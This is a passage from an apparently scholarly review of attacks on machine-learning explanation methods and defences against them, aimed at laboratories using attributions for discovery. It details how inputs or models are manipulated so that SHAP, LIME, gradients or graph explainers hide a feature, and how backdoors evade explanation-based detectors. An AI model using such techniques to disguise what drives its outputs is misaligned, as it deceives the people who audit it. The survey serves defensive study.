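Ghorbani and colleagues ran their main experiment on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small network, had classified correctly. They attacked simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity for a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels. With ε = 8, about 3% of the usual brightness scale, the top-k and mass-centre attacks badly disrupted the rankings without changing any label or affecting the network's confidence much. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to attack. The much smaller photographs in CIFAR-10 were also harder to attack, which fits the argument that many small shifts add up when there are many features.

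The control condition produced the most worrying result for scientists. When each pixel was randomly shifted up or down by 8, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, whichever attribution method was used. The overall shape of the attribution maps did not change substantially, so much of the loss probably came from pixels trading places with their neighbours, which a viewer would hardly notice. Similar swaps would matter in a shortlist of genes, because genes with adjacent ranks are not interchangeable.

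This experiment provides less evidence that an attacker can make an explanation highlight a chosen feature. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the targeted attack shifted the focus of all three methods to a cloud above the truck. Ghorbani and colleagues give no averages for this attack because a person has to choose the target region for each image.

Dombrowski and colleagues filled that gap. Their attacker chooses a complete target map hᵗ and minimises

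$$\|h(x+\delta)-h^{t}\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|^2$$

where h is the explanation, g is the network's full list of class probabilities, and γ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping those probabilities fixed. They took the target from a second photograph, so that a picture of a dog, for instance, ended up with the explanation of a picture of a cat. They ran 100 such attacks on each of six attribution methods, including gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. All the manipulated explanations closely resembled their targets and every photograph kept its label. The probabilities typically changed by about a thousandth, so even a careful comparison of the outputs would have revealed very little. The attack also worked on three other network designs.

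This is much stronger evidence than a scrambled ranking, because the attacker decides what the reader will see. It also requires more of the attacker, who needs the network's weights, hundreds of rounds of calculation for every image, and knowledge of which attribution method the reader will use.

*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) removes most of those requirements. The attacker sees only the model's predictions and explanations, and changes the photograph in a single step. Suppose the model classifies a photograph as a dog, with "cat" as its second choice. The attacker finds the photograph that the model classifies as a cat with the most confidence, gets its explanation, and selects the colour values with the highest positive scores. The attacker then blends those values into the dog photograph at the same positions, with a small weight α.

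They tested this on one photograph from each of 500 ImageNet classes, with three attribution methods and two networks. ResNet-18 is a conventional image network, and ViT-B16 is a transformer, a newer design. They measured change as the sum of the absolute differences in score, divided by the sum of the original absolute scores. Two explanations with equal totals and no overlap would differ by 200%. The table shows results for DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, with α at 0.03, the smallest value they tried.

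| Network | Share of positive features blended in | Change in explanation: attack | Change in explanation: random noise | Change in confidence under attack (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 0.33 |
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 1.06 |
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 67.4% | 53.5% | 2.47 |
| ViT-B16 | 1% | 25.9% | 11.0% | 0.34 |
| ViT-B16 | 10% | 71.9% | 31.5% | 1.08 |
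| ViT-B16 | 80% | 120.5% | 59.0% | 2.25 |

The attack clearly works on the transformer. On ResNet-18, its advantage over noise is small or absent unless the attacker blends in a large share of the features. At shares of 1% and 5%, noise changed the DeepLIFT SHAP explanation more than the attack did at every value of α. This suggests that much of the change on ResNet-18 comes from general instability rather than the choice of pixels, though that doesn't make the explanations any safer.

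The measure also doesn't show whether the ranking of features changed, which a discovery project would most want to know. Doubling every score would count as a 100% change, although the ranking would stay the same. The attacker doesn't choose which features score highly, so the method is better suited to corrupting an explanation than to making it support a particular false finding. Pesce and colleagues expect alterations to be easier to detect in signals, such as sensor traces, because signals usually have fewer values than images.

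### Molecules, medical text and scans

Chemists often represent a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and train a graph neural network to predict its properties. An explainer scores the edges and returns the highest-scoring ones as the part of the molecule responsible for the prediction. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) attacked three explainers by adding or deleting two edges per graph. One of their data sets was MUTAG, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria.

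Their attacker knows the explainer's objective function and which edges it originally selected, but not its internal settings. The attacker must keep the prediction correct and may not delete any of those edges, since that would trivially remove them from the explanation. The table shows the share of those edges that dropped out of the explanation for MUTAG.

| Explainer | Two random edges | Two chosen edges | Two edges chosen without knowing the objective function |
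|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 34.6% | 64.8% | 42.5% |
| PGExplainer | 44.7% | 64.8% | 49.0% |
| GSAT | 26.1% | 69.9% | 47.5% |

The attack took about four seconds per graph on a laptop. The altered molecules also misled four explainers of other types, whose explanations lost between 34.5% and 53.5% of their original edges, compared with 11% to 18% after random changes.

Probably few of these altered molecules could exist. Li and colleagues required the original and altered graphs to have a similar distribution of edges per node, using a test based on the power-law pattern common in large networks. That test would still allow a carbon atom to have five bonds. Li and colleagues tried two defences and judged neither effective enough. One compared the overall structure of the original and altered graphs, which were more than 95% similar, and the other limited what the attacker could see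 of the explainer. A routine check for impossible bonds would probably have caught some of the altered molecules, but they did not test one.

A more basic difficulty is that changing two bonds in a molecule makes it a different compound. People can see that a slightly altered photograph still shows the same dog, but they can't tell by looking whether an altered molecule is still toxic, or toxic for the same reason. The model's unchanged prediction isn't evidence of either. In some cases, a good explainer may be right to return a new explanation.

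In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, a different team (Li, Geisler and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by building synthetic graphs whose correct explanations they knew. Their attack, GXAttack, assumes full knowledge of the classifier and the explainer. They measured accuracy as the number of edges shared by the explanation and the correct answer, divided by the number in either. On one set of graphs with about 300 nodes, accuracy fell from 0.641 to 0.375 after the attack added or removed 5.6 edges on average. Changing 15 edges at random left it at 0.638. The attack changed only 0.2% of the predicted labels, but it moved the probabilities by 0.14 on average, which a user who had kept the original outputs would notice.

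The same experiment casts doubt on cosine similarity, a common measure of damage that equals one when two lists of scores are proportional. The explanations had a cosine similarity of 0.975 with the originals after the attack, but only 0.945 after the random changes, which did almost no harm. How much an explanation changes is therefore a poor guide to whether it has become wrong. The MUTAG figures measure only change, so part of the 26% to 45% loss from random edges, and part of the loss under attack, may be harmless reshuffling among edges that were never important.

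Attacks on text replace words. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) describes an early attack for general text and examines whether attacks transfer between models. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) shows word substitutions that sharply change the attributions while leaving the classifier's confidence unchanged. It measures fragility as the change in attribution divided by how noticeable the change in the text is. This is sensible because an attack that rewrites half the sentence shouldn't count for much.

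In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) extended this work to three biomedical benchmarks and found fragile explanations there too. They argue that evaluations should consider both whether an explanation reflects what the model did and whether a specialist would find it relevant, since an inaccurate explanation is more dangerous when it looks convincing. The choice of substitute words matters more in medicine than in, say, film reviews. "Hypertension" and "hypotension" differ by two letters and appear in similar sentences, but swapping them changes the patient's condition. A substitution that changes the diagnosis has the same flaw as an altered molecule, even if the model's prediction stays the same.

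The case that these attacks would work on medical images is mostly an extrapolation. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a doctor who uses an attribution map to decide where to take a biopsy, and the papers on the other two photograph attacks also cite medicine as a reason for concern, but all three teams ran their experiments on everyday photographs. Small changes in brightness are at least physically possible in a scan, unlike a fifth bond on a carbon atom, so there is no obvious reason why the attacks would fail. Still, experiments on scans are needed to find out whether a network trained on them is more or less sensitive than one trained on everyday photographs.

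### Averaging and smoothing the explanation

An attack on one attribution method often fails on another, which suggests combining several. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, scale each method's scores to add up to one and take the average. If a correct explanation exists, the squared error of the average is never larger than the mean squared error of the methods that go into it:

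$$\text{mean error of the methods}=\text{error of the average}+\text{disagreement among the methods}$$

The average therefore beats the typical method, though not necessarily the best one, and it gains most where the methods disagree.

Rieger and Hansen tested their defence against an attacker who knows the network and the exact mixture of methods. They used 100 photographs and the same kind of attack as Dombrowski and colleagues, and measured how much closer the attack brought the explanation to the attacker's target. The correlation with the target rose by between 0.74 and 0.82 for four single methods, and by 0.54 for the average of three methods. The overlap among the top 10% of pixels rose by between 0.40 and 0.49 for the single methods, and by 0.24 for the average. Averaging therefore weakened the attack, but the attacker still achieved much of the goal. On a third measure, squared error,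 the average was barely better than simple gradients.

Running several methods instead of one takes only a modest amount of extra computing. A bigger drawback may be that the methods measure somewhat different properties of the model, so it isn't clear what their average measures. The results on molecules also suggest that a second method is a weaker check for graphs, because those attacks carried over fairly well to other explainers.

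Dombrowski and colleagues tested two ways of smoothing the explanation, neither of which changes the predictions. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the record many times and averages the resulting gradients. Their own method, β-smoothing, uses the smoothed copy of the network described earlier. For a network with a single layer, they prove that the two methods give the same result if SmoothGrad averages over infinitely many noisy copies of the record with a suitable kind of noise. For deeper networks, they observed only that the maps look alike.

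For photographs that an attacker had already manipulated, stronger β-smoothing restored the original explanation. The attacker then targeted the smoothed explanation directly, in 100 attempts per method. The manipulated maps were much less similar to the target than without smoothing, and for some methods the changes to the photographs were also larger. β-smoothing needs one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

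Rieger and Hansen object that using one network to classify and a modified one to explain "defeats the purpose of the explanation". This objection is stronger for a bank customer who wants to know why a particular model refused a loan than for a laboratory that uses a model to find candidates. If the smoothed copy predicts as well as the original on held-out data, a biologist could use the copy for both prediction and explanation.

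### Training for stable attributions

A laboratory that trains its own model can train it to give more stable explanations. The usual approach is to minimise prediction error plus some multiple of the change in attribution under small input perturbations. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lists four such methods published between 2019 and 2022 and notes that they can make explanations more robust in practice but do not guarantee robustness.

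The penalty takes a lot of computation. Training already requires the gradient of the error, and the attribution is itself a gradient, so penalising changes in it requires second or higher derivatives at every step. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) proposes a substitute that needs less computation. It also targets top-k overlap instead of the correlation across all features, which makes it one of the few defences designed around something like a shortlist. Its experiments run attacks directly on the defended networks, using handwritten digits and small photographs.

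Robust training produces a different model, which may rely on different features. A scientist can accept this if the model remains accurate. However, stability under small input changes does not prevent an explanation from leaving out a redundant feature. In the example of two identical genes, the model that uses only gene A is linear, so its gradient is the same for every input, and gene B still receives no attribution.

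### Guarantees

Defences that survive known attacks may fail against new ones. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) report in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* that two earlier defences for graph explainers were ineffective against the attack with two chosen edges. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the result by more than a stated amount. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the defence.

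*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) gives an early certificate for the top K features. Rescale each attribution so that every score lies between 0 and 1, compute it for many noisy copies of the record, and let s_i be the average score of feature i. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then feature i stays above feature j under every change of length up to ρ, provided that

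$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(s_i)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right)\ge s_j$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is that moving the record by ρ can shift Φ⁻¹(s) by at most ρ/σ for any feature. In the worst case feature i falls by that much and feature j rises by the same amount, so a gap of 2ρ/σ is enough to keep them in order. Checking pairs of features in this way gives a minimum number of the top K that must remain.

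If ρ is a quarter of σ, a feature with an average score of 0.90 is guaranteed to stay above every feature that averages 0.78 or less. The guarantee weakens quickly as ρ grows, and in high-dimensional data, small changes to many features add up to a large ρ. For example, shifting every gene by 0.1 in a record of 1,000 genes, each scaled to a standard deviation of one, produces a change of length 0.1 × √1000, or about 3.2. Even if the noise is as large as the natural variation between samples (σ = 1), a feature that averages 0.999 is then guaranteed to outrank only features that average 0.0006 or less. Random errors of that length would do far less damage than the worst case, so the ranking might well be stable in practice, but the certificate couldn't guarantee it.

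Later certificates guarantee different properties. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) puts a lower limit on the cosine similarity between the attributions before and after any small change to the input. It also gives the largest change that keeps the similarity within a chosen tolerance. Such a limit is not very reassuring for discovery, because in the GXAttack result a cosine similarity of 0.975 went with a large loss of accuracy. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations* gives a more useful guarantee, that no change within the certified radius alters the certified map. All these certificates apply to the averaged scores, which may be blurrier than the originals.

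XGNNCert, the graph certificate of Li, Pang and colleagues, works by voting. A fixed rule assigns every possible edge to one of T groups. The method builds T mixed graphs, each containing the real edges of one group plus every possible edge, real or not, from some of the other groups. The classifier and the explainer run on each mixed graph, and the edges with the most votes form the explanation. Adding or deleting one real edge changes only one mixed graph, so an attacker who alters M edges can affect at most M of the T votes, which gives a deterministic guarantee.

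On one synthetic data set, XGNNCert guarantees that at least two of the five correct edges remain in the explanation after an attacker has altered 6.2 edges on average. Li and colleagues report no loss of accuracy when there is no attack. However, the method must run the classifier and the explainer up to T times, and its result can depend on how the nodes are numbered. Applying it to molecules also calls for some caution, because it works best when each mixed graph includes between 20% and 40% of the other groups. A molecule with 18 atoms has 153 possible bonds, so each mixed graph would contain roughly 30 to 60 of them, most of which don't exist in the molecule. The explainer would then be describing the network's behaviour on graphs that don't resemble real molecules.

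A certificate guarantees only that an attribution is stable. If a model relies on how long the hospital stored its samples, a certified attribution will consistently highlight the genes affected by storage time.

### Whether this threatens a laboratory

One objection to these experiments, based on a point Ghorbani and colleagues make about gradients, is that the scores correctly describe a fragile network. That is little help to a scientist studying tumours, because an imperceptible change to one sample does not change how the disease works. If the network's dependence on a gene vanishes under such a change, the gene's score was never good evidence about the disease. The objection does favour training a more stable network over repairing the explanation, since smoothing a fragile network's scores may hide a problem that the analyst ought to know about.

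Another fair objection is that hardly anyone could tamper with a laboratory's inputs. In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) sort explanation attacks on security software by who could carry them out. They conclude that anyone could in principle alter the input, though they rate such attacks as hard. This makes sense in their field, because the owner of a fraudulent website controls the page that the software examines. In a laboratory, only collaborators, sequencing services, the maintainers of public databases and the analysts themselves could alter the records. Most of them would find it easier to falsify a measurement outright, although crude falsification is more likely to change the predictions and attract attention.

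Discovery projects have some further protection because they usually average attributions over many records, whereas the experiments above score one record at a time. Suppose the scores for each record add up to one, a laboratory averages over 1,000 records, and the tenth gene on its shortlist has an average score of 0.02. To get an irrelevant gene onto the list, an attacker would have to alter 20 records if they could shift each record's entire score to that gene, or 200 if they could shift only a tenth of it. Someone with access to the whole file could do either, but an outsider who contributes a few samples probably couldn't do either.

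Measurement bias is the best reply to the point about access, because it requires neither access nor intent. A scanner that renders one part of the image slightly too bright does so for every patient. Averaging over many records tends to cancel random errors but not a shared bias. The evidence for this reply is indirect, however. The attacks show that harmful small changes exist, and the noise conditions show that some rankings are unstable even without an attacker, but neither shows that a real instrument's bias points in a harmful direction. In the synthetic graphs, 15 random changes did almost nothing, which suggests that most directions may be harmless.

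A laboratory can test whether small changes in its own data alter the attributions without knowing anything about attacks. If it has measured some samples twice, it can compute the attributions for both measurements of each sample and count how many of the top ten features they share. The two measurements should come from different instruments, because repeated measurements on the same instrument would have the same bias.

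## Experiments that alter the model

Laboratories often explain models that somebody else trained, such as a model downloaded from a public repository, shared by a collaborator or trained by a company for a fee. Anyone who handled the model beforehand could have changed its attributions for every record. Averaging over many records gives little protection, because all the scores may be biased in the same direction.

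### Fine-tuning a model to give false scores

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, usually to reduce its prediction error. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, add a second goal, so that the computer minimises

$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\times\text{distance from the attacker's preferred attributions}$$

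where λ sets how much the second goal counts. They fine-tuned three ImageNet networks against two attribution methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM combines gradients with the activity in a late layer of the network to highlight coarse regions of an image. One attack made the scores highlight the frame of every photograph, and another lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally ranked highest. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on 10,000 validation photographs.

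| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Frame highlighted (LRP) | Frame highlighted (Grad-CAM) | Top pixels suppressed (LRP) | Top pixels suppressed (Grad-CAM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5–72.1% | 87.5% | 89.2% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 73.0–74.7% | 83.2% | 97.3% | 61.5% | 99.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 72.3–73.7% | 26.6% | 81.8% | 53.8% | 98.3% |

Heo and colleagues chose the thresholds for success themselves, so these percentages are only a rough guide. They also tried to plant a specific false explanation by swapping the explanations for "elephant" and "fire engine" in pictures that contained both. This worked about 95% of the time on VGG19 with LRP, but at most 4% on DenseNet121. It therefore seems easier to spoil an explanation than to replace it with a chosen one, at least for some networks.

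Heo and colleagues tested whether one manipulated DenseNet121 had begun to rely on different pixels, which would have made its new scores accurate. They altered pixels in order of their scores and measured how much the prediction degraded. When they followed the original network's ranking, the manipulated network's predictions degraded about as much as the original's. Following the manipulated ranking degraded them less than altering pixels in random order did. The manipulated network still relied on much the same pixels as before, so the new scores were false even as a description of that network.

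A laboratory could run the second half of this test without the original model. If altering the top-ranked genes hurts the predictions less than altering random genes, something is wrong with the ranking. Adding random noise to the network's weights is a less useful check, because the manipulated and original networks lost accuracy at similar rates.

In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues ran a similar attack on tables of personal data, which resemble a gene table more closely than photographs do. They fine-tuned small neural networks with a penalty on the gradient of the prediction error with respect to one chosen feature. In a data set on income, SHAP ranked gender among the top five features for about 3,800 training records before the attack and almost none afterwards. Although the penalty targeted only the gradient, the count also fell from about 4,500 to 5 for integrated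 gradients and from about 4,000 to 29 for LIME.

Across four data sets and ten choices of feature, altering the model lowered its accuracy on test records by between 2.2 and 5.8 percentage points and changed between 7% and 19% of its predicted labels. Somebody who had the original model would easily notice these changes, but somebody who had only the modified model might think that the problem was hard.

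It is also unclear how much these models still used the hidden feature. Low gradients alone would not settle this, because a gradient can be small even for a feature that the output depends on. However, integrated gradients and SHAP also no longer showed gender as important, so the modified networks may have relied on it less and inferred it from other features, such as whether someone was a husband or a wife. But they were more accurate than networks trained with the chosen feature held constant, which suggests that the feature still helped in some way.

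Either case could mislead a laboratory. If the model no longer uses an important gene directly but infers its level from correlated genes, a low score for that gene describes the model accurately. But a biologist would be wrong to conclude from the score that the gene doesn't matter in the tissue.

Anders and colleagues changed the predictions much less. They trained a copy of each image network to match the original's outputs while producing an attribution map shaped like the number 42 for every image. The maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 would be a perfect match, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The manipulation also worked on images that the copy had not trained on. A single manipulated network produced false maps under plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients, so agreement among these three methods is weak evidence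 that an attribution is genuine.

Comparing less closely related methods would catch some attacks. When Heo and colleagues used Grad-CAM to make their networks highlight the frame, the attack succeeded against LRP in less than 6% of cases. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was also harder to manipulate. A convincing attack on it lowered VGG19's top-five accuracy, which is how often the correct label is among the network's top five predictions, by around 10%.

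Anders and colleagues tested their own defence, which keeps only the part of an attribution that lies along the data manifold. The filtered maps of the original and manipulated networks looked alike, and an attacker who trained against the filter directly had much less success than before. Using the filter requires estimating the manifold. For simple images, fitting a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours was enough. For CIFAR-10, the neighbours were too far apart, and training a network to learn the manifold took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. In studies with thousands of genes and a few hundred samples, the neighbours would probably also be too far apart, and there might be too little data to train a network well.

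### Models that recognise artificial inputs

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploit the fact that many of the altered records that LIME and SHAP create look artificial. Their manipulated model contains a switch. If the input looks real, a hidden model f makes the prediction, and if it looks artificial, a harmless model ψ does:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

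The model makes its real predictions with f, but LIME and SHAP mostly describe ψ. A classifier trained to tell real records from altered ones switches between the two.

Slack and colleagues tested this on three data sets from criminal justice and lending. In each, f used only race or gender, while ψ used one or two decoy features. An accurate explanation of f would always rank race or gender first. The table shows the share of held-out records for which that feature was not ranked first, and how often the model built to fool SHAP made the same prediction as f.

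| Data | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Same prediction as f (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: 6,172 defendants in Florida | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime: 1,994 US communities | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit: 1,000 loan applicants | 91% | 85% | Not tested | 80% |

The attack on LIME was nearly perfect and changed none of the predictions. The attack on SHAP changed up to a quarter of them, because the switch sometimes misclassified real records as artificial. SHAP's altered records keep some of the original values, which probably makes them harder to recognise. A model supplier would struggle to hide so many changed predictions if the laboratory had an independent idea of how accurate the model should be.

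The attack worked less well against SHAP with two decoy features than with one. Slack and colleagues attribute this to local accuracy, which fixes the sum of the scores. When no single feature accounts for ψ's output, SHAP tends to spread the credit over several features, and some can go to the feature the attacker wants to hide.

Changing the settings of LIME or SHAP did little to prevent the attacks. The attack on LIME worked equally well over a wide range of neighbourhood sizes. The attack on SHAP was designed for background data made of ten cluster centres, but it worked just as well with five or fifteen. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, whereas those built to fool SHAP sometimes fooled LIME too.

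SHAP is the more important target for science. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,151 articles that combined explanation methods with science. Of these, 4.9% used explanations to propose new hypotheses, and 70% of that group used SHAP.

The mechanism should carry over to laboratory data, because it needs only a difference between real and altered records. Genes that rise and fall together would probably make that difference easier to detect. However, the experiments hid the simplest possible rule, in which one feature determines the model's output, so they don't establish how well the attack would hide one gene among the dozens that a tumour classifier uses. The attack also requires somebody to build the switch deliberately, so a laboratory that trains its own model is at little risk.

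### Making the altered records realistic

If the altered records looked real, the switch could not detect them. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* proposes two ways to achieve this for Shapley values. An analyst can train a generative model to fill in the removed features, or train a model to directly estimate v(S), the output given only the features in S. Direct estimation performs well and is stable but is less flexible.

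In *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) tested realistic filling against the attack of Slack and colleagues, on the same three data sets. They compared three data generators and let the attacker train the switch with the same ones. The best generator used a set of random trees to learn which values occur together. With it, LIME correctly ranked race or gender as the most important feature much more often on the COMPAS and German Credit data. SHAP also improved, though less than LIME. Another generator, based on a neural network that compresses and reconstructs records, made LIME easier to fool than before, probably because its settings were poor.

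The defence failed for LIME on Communities and Crime, which has 100 closely related features. Some are the shares of different groups in a population, which must add up to one. If a generator gets such a total slightly wrong, its samples can be distinguished from real data. Biologists often use similar data, such as the relative abundances of gut bacteria, so this failure may be more relevant to science than the two successes.

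Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also tested IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by repeatedly replacing some of a record's values and averaging the changes in output. IME was already fairly robust without a new generator. The new generators hardly changed SHAP's and IME's explanations of honest models, but they changed LIME's considerably. An analyst who adopts the more secure version of LIME should therefore expect different scores even when nobody has tampered with the model.

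Knockoffs, synthetic copies of features that statisticians use mainly to control false discoveries, could also supply the missing values. If an analyst replaces any group of values in a real record with their knockoffs, the resulting record follows the same distribution as the real data. A switch that classifies one record at a time could then do no better than chance. The analyst can also generate all the knockoffs in advance instead of fitting a separate model for every combination of missing features.

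This protection can understate the importance of nearly redundant features. Suppose genes A and B always have identical levels. A knockoff of A must then match B, and so must equal A. Replacing either gene, or both, with knockoffs changes nothing, so both score zero even if the model depends on them completely. Exact duplicates are rare, but strongly correlated genes would lose some of their scores in the same way. The analyst also has to estimate the data distribution well enough to make good knockoffs, which is difficult with few samples.

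Anomaly detection instead looks for the model's switch from one behavior to another. An analyst can change a few values in a real record in ways that shouldn't affect the outcome much, then check whether the model's output jumps. In the COMPAS experiment, for instance, the predictions depend on race for real records but not for records that look artificial. A jump is only a warning sign, because models that haven't been manipulated can also behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data.

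### Explaining the predictions already made

Rawal and colleagues avoid altered records altogether. Their method, Rule of Thumb, takes the model's predictions on real records and asks how well each feature helps to guess them. If C(x) is the model's output for record x, the method looks for functions f_j, one per feature, such that

$$C(x)\approx F\Big(G+\sum_{j\in J} f_j(x_j)\Big)\quad\text{for every group of features } J$$

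Here G is a starting guess that uses no features, and F turns the total into a probability where necessary. Fitting repeatedly hides a random selection of features, so each function has to be useful whichever other features are present. The score of feature j is f_j(x_j). The method never runs the suspect model on a new input, so the switch never receives a made-up record to send to the harmless model.

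In ten experiments repeating the attack of Slack and colleagues, Rule of Thumb ranked the hidden feature first in more than 89% of explanations in every experiment, and in 100% in six of them. LIME and SHAP did so in 5% or less of explanations in all but one experiment. This is the strongest result of any defence against this attack, but the test suited the method. When f is a rule based on one feature, that feature predicts the output perfectly, and even a simple correlation would reveal it.

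Interactions between features would be harder. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two genes is active and 0 otherwise, and each gene is active in half the samples, independently of the other. Neither gene alone helps predict the output. Because Rule of Thumb adds up a separate function of each feature, its best prediction is always 0.5, so both genes score zero even though the model uses only those two genes.

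Redundant genes cause a milder problem. In the earlier model cA + (1 − c)B, A and B are always equal, average zero across the samples and are both 2 in the sample of interest. If the method fits by squared error and hides each gene half the time, both genes score 1.33 whatever c is. As with conditional filling, an attacker can't manipulate the ranking by changing c, but a reader can't tell from the scores which gene the model uses.

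### Backdoors that wait for a pattern

A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) fine-tuned an image network on a mixture of ordinary images and images with a trigger. In one experiment, the trigger was a small white square. The goal was to preserve the network's original predictions and explanations for ordinary images, while making it show an explanation chosen by the attacker, along with the correct prediction, for images with the trigger.

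The original network classified 91.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the backdoored versions scored between 90.9% and 91.8% on images without the trigger. On images with the trigger, their explanations showed the attacker's square, and accuracy was between 81.6% and 89.3%, depending on the attribution method and the training goal. One network could also respond to four triggers, each with its own false explanation.

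A second experiment more closely resembles selecting a shortlist of genes, because the features had no spatial arrangement and the reader would examine only the top ten. Noppel and colleagues used data on 129,728 Android apps and a network that predicts which are malicious. Their trigger was a set of ten rare web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without affecting how it works. For apps without the trigger, an average of 88% of the backdoored network's top ten features matched the original network's. With the trigger, 99.9% of the top ten came from the attacker's list of harmless-looking features, and the network classified all the malicious apps as harmless. This change in predictions helps someone distributing malware, but it would be a drawback for someone who only wanted to plant a biological finding.

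Some defences against ordinary backdoors use explanations to find the trigger, so they are vulnerable to backdoors that also manipulate the explanation. SentiNet, for example, cuts out the region that Grad-CAM highlights and pastes it onto other images to see whether it changes their predictions too. Noppel and colleagues found that this method distinguished images with and without a trigger at least 97% of the time for an ordinary backdoor. When the backdoor also hid the trigger from Grad-CAM, the figure fell to at most 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

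They found that a backdoor trained against one attribution method usually doesn't fool others, and suggest comparing several methods as a defence, but did not test this defence. An attacker could try to train against several methods at once, and Dimanov and colleagues' results on six methods make it plausible that this would work. Inspecting the network's weights may be a better way to detect these backdoors. Noppel and colleagues observed that they change the weights more than ordinary backdoors do, though an analyst would need a clean copy of the network for comparison. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) reports that the learned parameters of batch normalisation, a step that rescales activity inside the network, make such backdoors easier to install.

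Backdoors seem less threatening to discovery than the other two attacks. A model supplier who wants a gene falsely placed at the top of a ranking would do better to change the scores for all records, because records without a backdoor's trigger would dilute the effect. A trigger is mainly useful for passing inspection, since a laboratory that checks the model on its own clean samples will see unmanipulated explanations. The attacker must then get the trigger into the samples whose explanations it wants to change, which a company that supplies both the model and the measurements could do.

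### Proofs that an explanation came from a stated model

Some models are confidential, for instance because a company owns them or they might reveal patients' data. The laboratory has to trust the owner to run the attribution method honestly. *ExpProof* (2025) replaces this trust with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights but keeps them secret. For each record, the owner supplies the prediction, a LIME explanation and a proof. A verifier can check that the prediction and explanation came from the committed weights, and that LIME was run with the stated settings.

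This prevents the owner from inventing an explanation or secretly explaining a different model. It does not prevent the attacks described above, in which LIME runs correctly on a model designed to deceive. In one COMPAS example from Slack and colleagues, the attack changed LIME's weight for race from −0.42 to 0 and the decoy feature's from 0 to 0.42. If the stated settings used LIME's usual sampling, a proof would confirm that LIME produced those numbers.

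*ZKBoost* (2026) proves that a committed model is the result of running a stated training procedure on a committed data set. It covers XGBoost, a popular program that builds a model from many small decision trees. A supplier could not add a switch or fine-tune the scores afterwards without invalidating the proof. Combining it with a proof of the explanation would close a large gap, but both systems would have to refer to the same committed model.

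Even together, the two proofs wouldn't establish that the measurements in the data set are genuine. They also wouldn't prevent the supplier from training many models with different settings and committing to the one with the most convenient ranking. And proving that a description of the model is correct doesn't show that it is true of the disease. When the weights are public, the laboratory hardly needs a proof of the explanation, since it can compute the scores itself.

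### Retraining from the original data

A laboratory that has the training data can discard the supplied model and train a new one. This removes fine-tuned scores, switches and backdoors, as long as the attacker did not tamper with the data or the training software. Many laboratories, however, use somebody else's model because they lack the data or the computing power to train their own. Heo and colleagues similarly point out that regulators can't detect a hidden bias without the original model or its training data.

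Training the supplied model further on clean data takes less computation than retraining from scratch, but it may leave the manipulation in place. Suppose an attacker supplies the model 3A − 2B for the two identical genes, and the correct output in the laboratory's data is 1.2 times their shared level. Each training step changes a linear model's weights in proportion to the feature values. Because A and B have equal values, both weights change by the same amount. The result is 3.1A − 1.9B, which predicts perfectly but still makes B look like an inhibitor. Training from zero weights on the same data gives 0.6A + 0.6B. A penalty on large weights would gradually remove the difference between the attacker's two weights, and deep networks are more complicated, but retraining from scratch is clearly safer.

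However, retraining a model from scratch can also change its explanation, as shown by the reversed rankings that Caraker and colleagues measured. Rawal and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained several models to imitate Amazon's product rankings. All the models had test accuracy between 69% and 72%, but SHAP ranked their features differently. If a retrained model's explanation differs from that of the supplied model, that alone is poor evidence of tampering.

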